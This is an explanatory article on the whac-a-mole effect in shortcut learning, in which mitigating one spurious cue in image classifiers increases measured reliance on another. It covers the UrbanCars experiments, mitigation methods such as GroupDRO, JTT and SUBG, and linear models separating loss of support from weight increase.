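# When removing one shortcut makes a model rely more on another (the whac-a-mole effect)

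## Shortcuts, groups and ways to measure reliance

In machine learning, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the correct label in the training data but does not do so reliably once the model is in use. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, add that shortcuts are features a model can easily represent. Other authors call shortcuts spurious features or spurious attributes, and researchers who work on text usually use the term bias. A shortcut is one kind of learned proxy, which is a feature or goal that a trained system follows because it was correlated with the intended one in training.

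*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) cites a well-known case from medical imaging, in which models for diagnosing COVID became much less accurate when researchers removed cues such as hospital tags from the images. Li and colleagues object that most work on shortcuts assumes a dataset contains only one. Real images contain several, and training a model to drop one can make it less accurate on examples where another points to the wrong answer. They named this after whac-a-mole, the arcade game in which hitting one mole brings up the next. In the whac-a-mole effect, mitigating one shortcut increases measured reliance on another, compared with ordinary training. Measured reliance can increase even when the model uses the second shortcut no more than before.

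### One photograph, two shortcuts

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) built a dataset for classifying birds as waterbirds or landbirds. Its images are cut-out birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, some with a semi-transparent watermark stamped on top. The bird is the core feature, the cue that defines the label and that the model is meant to use. If most waterbirds in the training set appear in front of water with the watermark, and most landbirds appear on land without it, then the background and the watermark are shortcuts.

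Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the model to minimise its average error on the training examples, with no correction for shortcuts. This objective does not favour the bird over the water behind it, since both cues lower the average error. Makar and colleagues note that neural networks use backgrounds in this way even when the foreground object alone would be enough for the best possible performance.

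The training data also don't determine which cue is the core one. For an image of a waterbird on land, the correct label is "waterbird" if the bird defines the label and "land" if the scene does. Alavi proves a simple version of this for one core feature and one shortcut. On inputs where the two cues disagree, any classifier's accuracy with one cue as the core and its accuracy with the other as the core add up to one, so at least one of them is 50% or lower. Mitigation methods therefore need outside information about which cue is the core, and they differ largely in how they get it.

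### Eight groups

A group is the set of examples that have the same label and the same value for each shortcut attribute. Two kinds of bird, two backgrounds and a watermark that is present or absent give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 groups. Each additional binary shortcut doubles the number of groups.

These groups differ greatly in size. If each shortcut agrees with the label in 95% of a class, independently of the other, then both agree in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the class. Only the background disagrees in 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75%, only the watermark in another 4.75%, and both disagree in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. Li and colleagues used exactly these proportions in UrbanCars, their dataset of car images with two planted shortcuts. In a class of 4,000 training images, both shortcuts disagree with the label in only ten, and a model that got all ten wrong would lose a quarter of a percentage point in average accuracy.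 If the two shortcuts always disagreed with the label together, the group where both disagree would make up 5% of the class.

It often helps to pool the classes and group examples only by which shortcuts disagree with the label. A flip group is the set of examples in which a given set of shortcuts disagrees with the label and the rest agree, so two shortcuts give four flip groups.

Researchers usually summarise such results by worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over all groups. Li and colleagues object that with several shortcuts this number reflects only the groups where every shortcut misleads, so they added accuracy gaps. The accuracy gap for a shortcut is the accuracy on examples where that shortcut disagrees with the label and the other agrees, minus the accuracy on the training mix of groups. A gap of −15 means that accuracy is 15 points lower on those examples than on the training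 mix.

The two summaries can move in opposite directions, as in the invented numbers below. The right-hand column is for a model whose training covered the background, meaning that the mitigation method acted on that shortcut but not on the watermark.

| Accuracy (%) | Share of examples | Standard training | Background covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts agree with the label | 90.25% | 99 | 97 |
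| Only the background disagrees | 4.75% | 90 | 96 |
| Only the watermark disagrees | 4.75% | 92 | 80 |
| Both disagree | 0.25% | 40 | 78 |
| Training mix | 100% | 98.1 | 96.1 |

Worst-group accuracy nearly doubles, from 40 to 78, and the background gap almost disappears, going from −8.1 to −0.1. But the watermark gap grows from −6.1 to −16.1, which is not visible in worst-group accuracy alone. Accuracy on the training mix, the baseline for both gaps, also changes. Because a gap is a difference from that baseline, a method that makes a model worse everywhere can show small gaps, so gaps should be read alongside the accuracies used to calculate them.

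### Three ways to measure reliance

The usual evidence of reliance is accuracy by group. It directly measures errors that users would meet, but it needs a test set with shortcut labels, which record the value of the shortcut in each example. It can also miss reliance on one shortcut when others predict the same label. Alavi trained networks on images with four planted shortcuts and found that when a single shortcut disagreed with the label, accuracy mostly stayed at 93% or higher, because the other three outweighed it. In most training runs, the dependence became clear once two shortcuts disagreed with the label at the same time. Someone who had checked the shortcuts one at a time would have concluded that the network barely relied on them, even though it made almost no use of the core feature. A more important limit for the whac-a-mole effect is that a drop in a group's accuracy shows that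 the model now makes errors there, but not why.

Editing the shortcut alone, with everything else in the input fixed, gets closer to the cause. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, build a measure called robust error on this idea:

$$\text{RobustError}(M) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{s'} \ell\big(y, M(z, s')\big)\Big]$$

Here $z$ stands for the core features, $y$ for the label and $\ell$ for the loss on one example. For each example, the formula uses the shortcut value $s'$ that gives model $M$ the highest loss, then averages these losses over examples. A model that ignores the shortcut has a robust error equal to its ordinary error, so the difference between the two indicates reliance on the shortcut.

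Alavi instead measures how far the model's raw score, the margin in favor of one class over the other, moves on average when the shortcut flips. This can reveal reliance that a count of changed predictions misses. In a test with eight redundant shortcuts, the score revealed all eight, while counting changed predictions revealed none in three of five training runs because no single edit was enough to change the answer.

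The score has no fixed unit. In an early version of Alavi's four-shortcut experiment, flipping the same corner patch changed the score by about 15 in one training run and about 37 in another, and Alavi advises comparing only the order of the shortcuts across runs. This is a problem because measuring the whac-a-mole effect always means comparing two separately trained models. Dividing the change from flipping a shortcut by the change from swapping the bird itself would cancel a scale common to both, but the ratio would also change whenever the model's use of the bird changed.

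The edits also have to change the shortcut without altering the rest of the image. Researchers can do this when they have composed the images from layers and can swap one out, but a person's gender in a photograph isn't a separate layer. Image generators can attempt such edits, but when Alavi used one, only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed an automatic check changed the type of background. Edits that fail to change the background type make reliance look smaller than it is, while edits that damage the bird make it look larger.

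The remaining approach is to test whether a separate classifier can predict the shortcut's value from the model's internal features, the numbers that its last layer receives. In a related method, Makar and colleagues compare the distribution of these features between examples with one value of the shortcut and examples with the other, and penalise the difference during training.

The comparison goes wrong on raw training data. Even a model that looked at nothing except the bird would have different features for water scenes and land scenes, simply because different birds appear in them. Makar and colleagues therefore first give each example the weight

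$$u(y, v) = \frac{P(y)\,P(v)}{P(y, v)}$$

where $v$ is the value of the shortcut. With two classes of equal size and 95% agreement, an example whose shortcut agrees with its label gets the weight 0.25/0.475, about 0.53, and one whose shortcut disagrees gets 0.25/0.025 = 10. After this weighting the label and the shortcut are independent, and whatever difference remains in the features no longer comes from the link between them.

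A shortcut that is present in the features need not affect the output. Alavi retrained only the last layer of a standard-trained bird classifier on edited images, and worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 95.7%. The other layers were frozen, so the features held as much information about background and watermark as before, and testing them for this information would have shown no change. A negative result is more informative, because if even a flexible classifier can't find the shortcut in the features, the last layer can't use it.

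### Loss of support and weight increase

Suppose the bird classifier adds up points for the correct label. The bird adds 3. The background adds 2 if it agrees with the label and subtracts 2 if it doesn't, and the watermark adds or subtracts 4 in the same way. A photograph with a helpful background and a misleading watermark scores 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, and the model gets it right. If training then makes the model ignore the background, the same photograph scores 3 − 4 = −1, and the model gets it wrong.

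The watermark counts for 4 points in both models, so switching it would move the score by 8 in both. The difference is loss of support, because the background used to push this photograph's score in the right direction and no longer does. The same change can help the worst group. When both shortcuts mislead, the score goes from 3 − 2 − 4 = −3 to 3 − 4 = −1, which is closer to correct. Loss of support can also affect photographs with no misleading cue. If the bird is blurred or half hidden, the prediction may have depended on two helpful shortcuts together, and Alavi found that groups with no remaining misleading cue lost accuracy for this reason.

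Weight increase is a change in the model itself. If the watermark initially contributes 2 points instead of 4, the photograph with the misleading watermark scores 3 + 2 − 2 = 3 and is classified correctly. When training removes the background cue, the model has to fit the same labels with the remaining cues, and the watermark's contribution grows to 4. The photograph now scores 3 − 4 = −1, as in the earlier example, but switching the watermark changes the score by 8, up from 4. Khani and Liang give a small regression example in which removing one of two shortcuts raises the weight on the other from 2/3 to 1.

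Loss of support and weight increase can look identical in a table of group accuracies, and papers have called both amplification. In loss of support, the mitigation exposes a dependence on the watermark that the model already had, while in weight increase it makes that dependence stronger. Both can happen in one training run. Telling how much of each occurred requires editing only the watermark and comparing the effect on the model before and after mitigation.

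### Where mitigation methods get their information

Some methods use shortcut labels to reweight or balance the training data. GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) puts more weight on the groups with the highest loss during training, and SUBG discards examples until the groups are equal in size. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) keeps the trained features fixed and refits only the last layer on data balanced by group. Domain-independent training also uses shortcut labels. If the labels record the background but not the watermark, these methods divide the data into four groups instead of eight and do not correct for the watermark.

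When nobody has labelled the shortcut, some methods guess the labels from a model that is undertrained or biased, on the theory that such a model has mostly learned the shortcut so far:

- Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a model briefly, collects the examples it gets wrong, and trains again with those examples weighted up, by a factor of 50 or 100 in Alavi's runs.
- EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) uses an early model to split the training data into two parts that stand in for the missing groups.
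- LfF assigns graded labels on the assumption that models learn shortcuts early.
- DebiAN trains the model that guesses the labels alongside the model it is meant to correct.

Some of these methods still use group labels, even though they sound label-free. For example, Alavi points out that JTT uses validation data with group labels to choose its settings.

Augmentation alters the cue in the images, for instance by swapping backgrounds or stamping the watermark on images at random. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, lists this alongside masking the cue and adding new examples that break its link with the label. The person designing the augmentation must know what kind of shortcut to look for but does not need to annotate each image. Models may still rely somewhat on a shortcut that the augmentation targets. When Alavi edited only half of the training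 images, the shortcut still predicted the label in the other half, and the models continued to rely on it, though less.

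## The UrbanCars experiments with two planted shortcuts

Li and colleagues assembled the UrbanCars images from separate parts because it is easiest to test whether removing one shortcut worsens another when researchers control both. The task is to classify a car as urban or country by its body type. Sedans, hatchbacks and coupes mostly count as urban, and SUVs, pickup trucks and vans as country. One shortcut is the background, which is either an urban place, such as an alley or gas station, or a forest, field or desert road. The other is an object to the right of the car, such as a fire hydrant, stop sign or parking meter for urban, and a cow, horse or sheep for country.

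The cars come from Stanford Cars, the backgrounds from the scene collection Places, and the objects from LVIS, an image collection with an outline for each object. The square around the car is half as wide as the image, and the square around the object is a quarter as wide as the image. To avoid stray cues, the team removed background photographs in which a segmentation model found people, cars or any of the objects.

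The 8,000 training images have the 95% correlations described earlier, while the validation and test sets have no such correlation. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a later paper that uses the dataset, reports that these two sets have 1,000 images each, which is 125 for each of the eight groups.

### Standard training and the three gaps

Li and colleagues report accuracy gaps for images in which the background misleads, the object misleads, or both do. Because the test set is balanced, they estimate accuracy on the training mix by weighting each group's test accuracy by the group's share of the training set. Each gap is the accuracy on the misleading images minus this weighted accuracy.

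With standard training, a ResNet-50 (a common image network) reached 97.6% accuracy on the training mix, with a background gap of −15.3, an object gap of −11.2 and a combined gap of −69.2. Its accuracy was therefore 82.3% where only the background misled, 86.4% where only the object did, and 28.4% where both did, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. The group frequencies imply that accuracy was about 99% where both shortcuts agreed with the label.

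Later papers convert these gaps into worst-group accuracy. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) adds the largest gap to the training-mix accuracy, and *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) lists 28.4% as the worst-group accuracy of standard training. But each gap combines urban and country cars, so accuracy on the worst of the eight groups can be lower than these figures. When Alavi rebuilt UrbanCars and repeated standard training, accuracy with both shortcuts misleading was 37.1% for urban and country cars combined, but 20.0% for the lowest group.

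### Labels for one shortcut or for both

Li and colleagues then trained networks with four methods that use shortcut labels: GroupDRO, domain-independent training, SUBG and DFR. They tested each method in three settings, with labels for both shortcuts, for the background only, or for the object only. In each setting, they used the available labels to compute worst-group accuracy on the validation set and kept the epoch (pass through the training data) that scored best, so the baseline for standard training differs slightly between settings. The table converts the published gaps into accuracies.

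| Labels used | Method | Training mix (%) | Only background misleads (%) | Only object misleads (%) | Both mislead (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Standard training | 97.8 | 83.2 | 86.5 | 29.3 |
| Background | GroupDRO | 96.0 | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| Background | Domain-independent | 94.7 | 96.9 | 67.7 | 69.5 |
| Background | SUBG | 92.6 | 93.9 | 56.2 | 56.8 |
| Background | DFR | 97.4 | 87.6 | 83.8 | 38.5 |
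| Object | Standard training | 97.6 | 82.2 | 86.6 | 28.8 |
| Object | GroupDRO | 95.7 | 64.3 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
| Object | Domain-independent | 94.2 | 58.1 | 97.0 | 58.4 |
| Object | SUBG | 93.1 | 32.9 | 95.6 | 30.7 |
| Object | DFR | 97.4 | 78.3 | 88.8 | 32.5 |
| Both | Standard training | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| Both | GroupDRO | 91.6 | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |
| Both | Domain-independent | 89.0 | 86.8 | 88.0 | 89.4 |
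| Both | SUBG | 71.1 | 66.4 | 70.8 | 64.8 |
| Both | DFR | 89.7 | 79.0 | 82.8 | 44.5 |

GroupDRO trained with background labels cut the background gap from −14.6 to −4.2 but widened the object gap from −11.3 to −26.9. SUBG trained with object labels moved the object gap to +2.5 but widened the background gap from −15.4 to −60.2. In all eight single-label runs, the gap for the labelled shortcut shrank and the gap for the other one grew.

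At the same time, accuracy where both shortcuts mislead rose in all eight runs, by between 1.9 points (SUBG with object labels) and 40.2 points (domain-independent training with background labels). The lowest of the three flip-group accuracies in each run was also higher than standard training's lowest, so anyone looking only at the worst flip group would have counted every run as an improvement.

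With labels for both shortcuts, no gap was wider than in standard training. The combined gap shrank from −69.2 to −16.4 for GroupDRO and −6.3 for SUBG, and domain-independent training eliminated it (+0.4). Part of this improvement reflects lower accuracy on the training mix, the baseline for the gaps. GroupDRO narrowed the background gap from −15.3 to −10.9 even though its accuracy where only the background misleads fell from 82.3% to 80.7%, because its accuracy on the training mix fell by six points. SUBG's gaps are small mainly because its accuracy is low everywhere. Only domain-independent training was more accurate than standard training on all three flip groups, but it lost 8.6 points on the training mix.

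The moving baseline doesn't account for the wider gaps in the single-label runs. Accuracy on the training mix fell in those runs too, so the gaps understate how much accuracy dropped on the affected groups. For example, GroupDRO with background labels widened the object gap by 15.6 points, while accuracy on images where only the object is misleading fell by 17.4 points.

### How much of this is loss of support

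In slides about the paper, Li and colleagues define amplifying a shortcut as increasing its accuracy gap relative to standard training. That definition covers both loss of support and weight increase. The team did not edit single cues in UrbanCars to tell these two effects apart, but the accuracies in the table allow a rough check.

If a method stops the network from using the object and changes nothing else, accuracy on images with a misleading background should be the same whether or not the object agrees with the label. It should also lie between the two values from standard training, 82.2% and 28.8%. The midpoint, 55.5%, is a reasonable guess if the network loses about as many correct answers when the object no longer helps as it gains when the object no longer misleads. Domain-independent training with object labels produced 58.1% and 58.4%, close to what removing the object's influence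 alone would give.

SUBG with object labels produced 32.9% and 30.7%. The two values are again nearly equal, so the object hardly mattered, but they are more than 20 points below the halfway mark. Loss of support is unlikely to explain this, because accuracy in the group where both shortcuts mislead should have risen substantially once the object stopped mattering, but it rose by only 1.9 points. The background must have gained influence relative to the car. Accuracies alone can't show whether the network used the background more or the car less.

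The same comparison can be made for all eight single-label runs by averaging accuracy over the two groups in which the unlabelled shortcut misleads. In six runs, this average stayed within four points of the average under standard training. It fell by about 24 points for SUBG with object labels and rose by about 11 for domain-independent training with background labels. So in most runs, the errors linked to the unlabelled shortcut moved from one group to the other without becoming much more common overall. This suggests that most of the widening in the gaps came from loss of support.

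### The images that SUBG throws away

SUBG may have done badly because it discards so much data. *GRIT* (2025) gives the training counts for each class: 3,610 images in which both shortcuts agree with the label, 190 in which only the background disagrees, 190 in which only the object does, and 10 in which both do. With labels for one shortcut, SUBG divides the data into four groups, the smallest of which have 190 + 10 = 200 images. Cutting all four to that size leaves 800 of the 8,000 training images. With labels for both shortcuts, there are eight groups, the smallest with 10 images, so only 80 remain. A training set that small probably explains why accuracy on the training mix dropped to 71.1%.

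When the data are balanced using object labels, the background still agrees with the car's label in about 760 of the 800 remaining images. The background predicts the label as well as before, but the network has only a tenth as many cars from which to learn to tell a sedan from a pickup truck. Balancing may therefore make the network learn body type, the core feature, less well and rely more on the background, the unlabelled shortcut. Li and colleagues did not test this inference.

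Some of their other results fit the idea. GroupDRO and domain-independent training keep all 8,000 images, and with object labels their background gaps widened less, to −31.4 and −36.1. DFR balances the data as SUBG does, but only for the last layer, so its features still come from the whole training set, and its background gap widened only to −19.1. But DFR also did less to correct the labelled shortcut, narrowing the object gap from −11.0 to −8.6, which is why Li and colleagues call last-layer retraining the more conservative strategy.

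DFR also did much better in Alavi's rebuild. Li and colleagues refitted the last layer on a balanced subset of the training images, which contains 80 images when both labels are used, and the combined gap was −45.2. Alavi refitted it on up to 1,000 balanced validation images, and the gap was −3.6. The validation images were also new to the network, which had already trained on the 80 images.

The data-loss account explains one result less well. SUBG discards just as many images when it has background labels, yet accuracy with a misleading object, averaged over both kinds of background, barely changed. The network may need more data to learn the object than the background. If so, a small training set would hurt accuracy more when the background is the remaining shortcut. Standard training on 800 randomly chosen images would be a useful control. If the background gap also widened sharply there,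 the lost data would be the likely cause.

### Augmentations that target no shortcut or one

Li and colleagues also tried methods that use no shortcut labels in training. Several are augmentations meant to improve accuracy in general, not to counter a particular shortcut. CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to the area each image takes up, had the worst result. The object gap narrowed from −11.2 to −4.8, but the background gap widened from −15.3 to −45.0 and the combined gap from −69.2 to −86.5. Accuracy was 51.6% on images where only the background was misleading and 10.1% where both shortcuts were.

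Losing the object's support can't fully explain this. Accuracy fell by 18 points on images in which both cues mislead, and those images would have become easier if the network had merely stopped using the object. Li and colleagues' explanation is that labels based on area train the network to predict whatever fills most of the image, which is usually the background. They found the same problem on Waterbirds, an older bird dataset in which the background is the only planted shortcut. CutMix lowered worst-group accuracy there from 73.9% to 47.4%.

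CF+F augmentation targets the surroundings of the car. In some copies of an image it covers the car with grey, and in others it replaces everything outside the box around the car with random noise. The object gap disappeared (+0.4) and the combined gap shrank to −19.4, but the background gap widened from −15.3 to −16.0. Li and colleagues count this widening as amplification. They also count the results of Cutout, which blanks out part of an image and widened the background gap to −15.8, and AugMix, which blends several distorted copies of an image and widened the object gap to −12.1.

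Differences this small are weak evidence. The team averaged six training runs with different random seeds but published no measure of spread. Each gap is based on 250 test images, so one image accounts for 0.4 points. AugMix lowered accuracy from 86.4% to 86.1% on images where only the object is misleading, a drop of less than one image on average, and Cutout's change is equally small. Most of the apparent widening of the gap under AugMix comes from its slightly higher accuracy on the training mix.

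Some methods avoided the effect. Mixup, which blends whole images and their labels, narrowed all three gaps a little. SD, which penalises large output scores, left the background gap almost unchanged at −15.0 and narrowed the object gap to −3.6. Accuracy on images where both shortcuts mislead rose to 61.2%, more than twice the figure for standard training. Last Layer Ensemble, which Li and colleagues propose, narrowed every gap, but it requires knowing the type of each shortcut in advance.

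### Why guessed labels find one shortcut at a time

For JTT and EIIL, the number of epochs for which the early reference model had trained turned out to decide which shortcut they removed.

| Method | Epochs for the reference model | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | – | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| JTT | 1 | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| JTT | 2 | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
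| EIIL | 1 | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
| EIIL | 2 | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |

To explain the switch, Li and colleagues compared a standard-trained network's early predictions on the balanced validation set with the labels of the car, the background and the object. A 50% match would mean no relation. After one epoch, the predictions matched the background in 82.6% of images and the object in 60.6%. At that stage, the network's mistakes are mostly on images with a misleading background. JTT gives those images more weight, so the final model learns to rely less on the background, while the object stays correlated with the label.

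By the second epoch, agreement with the background had fallen to 71.2% and agreement with the object had risen to 71.8%, according to the paper's text. The values in its plot are 71.0% and 71.2%. Either way, the two shortcuts were almost tied, so the training-order explanation works well for the first epoch but less well for the second. If the reference model uses both shortcuts equally, its mistakes should help reduce both gaps, but JTT and EIIL narrowed only the object gap and widened the background gap compared with standard training.

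Training the reference model for longer did not help. With 40, 50 or 60 epochs, JTT ended up close to standard training, with gaps of −15.8, −10.7 and −69.3 in the 40-epoch case. Presumably the reference model by then classifies nearly all the training images correctly and leaves few mistakes to learn from. The team also extended LfF with a second biased network, hoping the two networks would pick up different shortcuts, but all three gaps were slightly worse than in standard training. These methods also had some help, because the team still chose the stopping epoch using validation labels for both shortcuts.

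Li and colleagues report only runs with 95% correlations. Which shortcut a network learns first probably depends on how strong and visible each one is, so the switch between the first and second epoch may be specific to this dataset.

Later papers report more success without training labels for the shortcuts. The method in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, called SPARE, clusters the images of each class by the network's early outputs, so it can separate more than two groups. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* lists SPARE's worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars as 76.9%, against 28.4% for standard training. It reports 71.6% for its own method, which trains a pair of models. SPARE's accuracy on the training mix was 96.6%, so its largest gap was 19.7 points. That is large enough that its background or object gap could still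 be wider than in standard training, and worst-group accuracy alone isn't enough to tell.

The SPARE result also needs confirmation. Alavi found no released code and re-implemented the method from the paper. Even with the published optimiser settings, accuracy was only 52.6% on images where both shortcuts mislead the model.

### A wider gap with less reliance

Alavi also repeated JTT with a one-epoch reference model. The rebuilt images keep the car, background and object as separate layers, which allows a direct check on reliance. Averaged over three training runs, JTT narrowed the background gap from −8.3 to −1.2 but widened the object gap from −10.1 to −16.4, the same pattern that Li and colleagues found. The standard deviation of the wider object gap was 4.7 points, so its exact size is uncertain.

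Swapping only the object, however, suggests that the networks relied on it less after JTT. The swap changed 13.7% of their predictions, compared with 18.0% for the standard-trained networks. If JTT had only reduced their reliance on the background, the swap should have changed more predictions, because less would have been left to outweigh the object. Accuracy fell from 88.4% to 75.8% on images where only the object misleads, but rose from 37.1% to 75.7% where both shortcuts mislead. Averaged over both kinds of background, accuracy on images with a misleading object rose by about 13 points, which is consistent with the swap results. By Li and colleagues' definition, JTT amplified the object shortcut, even though the networks' predictions depended on the object less than before.

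## Two linear models of why removing one shortcut can hurt

When correcting one shortcut causes more errors tied to another, the model may be relying more on the second shortcut, or it may only have lost the first one's contribution to correct predictions. Linear models are simple enough to show how each can happen. In a regression model that Khani and Liang analyse, removing one shortcut raises the weight on another. In a classification model that Alavi analyses, the weight on the second shortcut can stay the same while the model starts to misclassify some groups it had classified correctly.

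### Weight increase with more features than examples

In Khani and Liang's model, each example has a vector $z$ of several core features, and the target is an exact weighted sum of them, $y = \theta^{\star\top} z$. Each shortcut is another weighted sum of the same features, $s_i = \beta^{i\star\top} z$. There is no noise, so the shortcuts add no information about the target beyond what the core features provide.

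The training set has fewer examples than core features, so many sets of weights fit it perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training ends at the set with the smallest sum of squares, the minimum-norm solution, citing earlier work on where gradient descent converges. In that solution, the weight on shortcut $i$ is

$$\hat{w}_i = \frac{a_i - \sum_{j \neq i} c_{ij}\, \hat{w}_j}{1 + c_{ii}}$$

Here $a_i = \theta^{\star\top} \Pi \beta^{i\star}$ measures how closely shortcut $i$ follows the target, and $c_{ij} = \beta^{i\star\top} \Pi \beta^{j\star}$ measures how much shortcuts $i$ and $j$ overlap. The matrix $\Pi$ projects onto the span of the training examples, so both measures ignore anything outside that span. For each other shortcut, the sum subtracts its overlap with shortcut $i$ times its weight. A shortcut therefore gets less weight when it overlaps with others that already have weight.

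Khani and Liang illustrate this with three core features, two shortcuts and a single training example. The true target is $2z_1 + 2z_2 + 2z_3$, and the shortcuts are $s_1 = z_1 - 3z_2$ and $s_2 = z_1 - 3z_3$. The training example is $z = (1, 0, 0)$, so both shortcuts equal 1 and the target is 2. The formula gives $\hat{w}_1 = (2 - \hat{w}_2)/2$ and the same with the indices swapped, so both weights are 2/3. The first core feature also has weight 2/3, and the three contributions add up to 2. Without $s_2$, $\hat{w}_1$ rises to $2/2 = 1$, and the first core feature's weight is also 1.

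The increase follows from the preference for small squared weights. The sum of squares is 4/3 for three weights of 2/3, 2 for two weights of 1, and 4 for a single weight of 2. Spreading the prediction over more cues therefore makes the sum smaller, and when one cue disappears, each of the others takes a larger share.

Since the shortcuts are themselves sums of core features, each fitted model can be rewritten in terms of the core features alone:

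| Model | Prediction | At $z = (1,1,0)$ | At $z = (1,0,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True target | $2z_1 + 2z_2 + 2z_3$ | 4 | 4 |
| Both shortcuts | $2z_1 - 2z_2 - 2z_3$ | 0 | 0 |
| Only $s_1$ | $2z_1 - 3z_2$ | −1 | 2 |
| No shortcuts | $2z_1$ | 2 | 2 |

Removing $s_2$ makes the prediction worse where the second core feature varies and better where the third does. Removing both shortcuts improves the prediction in both cases. Khani and Liang also prove that removing the only shortcut never increases robust error, which is the average loss at the worst value of the shortcut. Here, removing $s_2$ makes the model more sensitive to $s_1$ because $s_1$ is still available.

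### When the weight goes up

For two shortcuts, the formula implies that removing $s_2$ changes the weight on $s_1$ by

$$\frac{c_{12}\, \hat{w}_2}{1 + c_{11}}$$

Khani and Liang's condition for an increase is that the two shortcuts are positively correlated in the directions the training data span, so that $c_{12}$ is positive. If $c_{12}$ is zero, the weight doesn't change. Because the expression also contains $\hat{w}_2$, the removed shortcut must have had a positive weight too, which positive correlation does not guarantee. Suppose two training examples have core features (1, 0) and (0, 1) and targets 1 and 0. If $s_1$ is 1 in both, and $s_2$ is 0 in the first and 1 in the second, the shortcuts are positively correlated in this sense, but $s_2$ gets a weight of −0.2 because it offsets part of $s_1$'s contribution. Removing $s_2$ lowers the weight on $s_1$ from 0.4 to 0.33. Shortcuts that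 each push predictions toward the correct label, like the background and watermark in the bird images, are more likely to meet both conditions.

With more training data, removing a shortcut no longer lowers accuracy, but it can still make the model more sensitive to another shortcut. Khani and Liang trained a small network on pairs of handwritten digits, where the second digit was the shortcut, and the accuracy difference between models with and without it shrank as the training set grew. In their three-feature example, every model in the table would predict perfectly if the training data covered all three directions and the shortcuts kept their relation to the core features. Removing $s_2$ would still change the weight on $s_1$ from −1/3 to −4/11, a small increase in size that would affect predictions only if someone edited $s_1$ by itself.

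Balancing the data does not guarantee a weight of zero either. In another of their examples, the shortcut equals 1 at both training points, while the target is 1 at one and 0 at the other. The minimum-norm solution still gives the shortcut a weight of 1/3, because a constant cue works like an intercept and allows smaller weights elsewhere. Methods that only break the statistical link between a shortcut and the label may therefore leave some reliance on the shortcut. Khani and Liang also found signs of weight increase in a network trained on face photographs, though their proofs cover only the linear case.

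### An additive rule for groups

Alavi models classification with two equally common classes. The paper is a recent single-author preprint, and Alavi discloses that AI tools helped draft the proofs and design and run the experiments. The central result is short enough to check by hand.

Every cue, core or shortcut, points to the correct class with a fixed probability $p$. Once the class is known, the cues are independent of one another. The salience of a cue is the log-odds that it agrees with the label:

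$$s = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A cue that agrees 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1 and a salience of 2.20. At 95% the odds are 19 to 1 and the salience is 2.94, while a cue that agrees half the time has a salience of zero.

Odds from independent cues multiply, so their logarithms add. With unlimited data, logistic regression learns exactly this sum, in which each cue adds its salience to the score of the class it points to. Suppose a mitigation method randomises the background in every training image. The background then agrees with the label half the time and drops out of the sum. The other cues agree with the label as often as before and keep their saliences.

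For a flip group, the score in favour of the correct class is its margin:

$$M = s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\substack{\text{uncovered,}\\ \text{agreeing}}} s_j \;-\; \sum_{\substack{\text{uncovered,}\\ \text{disagreeing}}} s_j$$

The model classifies the group correctly if $M$ is positive. Alavi's flip groups contain only examples whose core cue agrees with the label, so with a core agreement of 90%, they leave out a tenth of the data, such as birds that look like the other kind.

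Suppose the bird agrees with the label 90% of the time and the background and watermark 95% each. The margins are as follows, calculated before rounding the saliences:

| Flip group | Nothing covered | Background covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts agree | 8.09 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Only the background disagrees | 2.20 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Only the watermark disagrees | 2.20 | **−0.75** | 2.20 |
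| Both disagree | **−3.69** | **−0.75** | 2.20 |

Covering only the watermark gives the same pattern as the middle column, with the watermark and background swapped. The model fails on one of the four groups when nothing is covered. Covering the background raises that to two, because a helpful background can no longer outweigh a misleading watermark.

Covering an agreeing shortcut lowers a group's margin by that shortcut's salience. The group goes from right to wrong exactly when its margin was positive but no larger than that salience. Here the margin was 2.20 and the salience was 2.94.

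Worst-group accuracy, by contrast, never falls as the method covers more shortcuts. The worst group's margin is lowest when every uncovered shortcut disagrees, when it equals the core's salience minus the sum of the uncovered saliences. Covering another shortcut removes a term from that sum, so the lowest margin always rises, here from −3.69 to −0.75 to 2.20. Accuracy may not rise with it, and in this example it stays at zero until the method covers both shortcuts.

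Accuracy on the training mix moves the other way, falling from 98.8% with nothing covered to 95% with one shortcut covered and 90% with both. These figures also count the images whose bird is misleading. The shortcuts help on data like the training data, so a model that ignores them is less accurate there.

### When partial coverage is enough

The model classifies every flip group correctly once the core outweighs the sum of the uncovered shortcuts. For example, suppose the core agrees 90% of the time and three shortcuts agree 95%, 75% and 70% of the time. The shortcuts then have saliences of 2.94, 1.10 and 0.85. Covering only the largest leaves a sum of 1.95, which is less than the core's 2.20, so the model classifies every group correctly, with a lowest margin of 0.25.

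Covering the two smaller shortcuts instead takes more work and gives a worse result. The remaining shortcut, at 2.94, still outweighs the core, so the margin for the group in which only that shortcut disagrees falls from 1.20 to −0.75. Alavi shows that covering shortcuts in order of decreasing salience reaches a sufficient set in the fewest steps.

Covering one shortcut isn't always enough. In an example from the paper, the core feature agrees with the label 80% of the time, and the three shortcuts agree with it 95%, 88% and 60% of the time. Covering the 95% shortcut makes the model get two groups wrong that it previously got right. Covering the 88% shortcut as well makes it get every group right.

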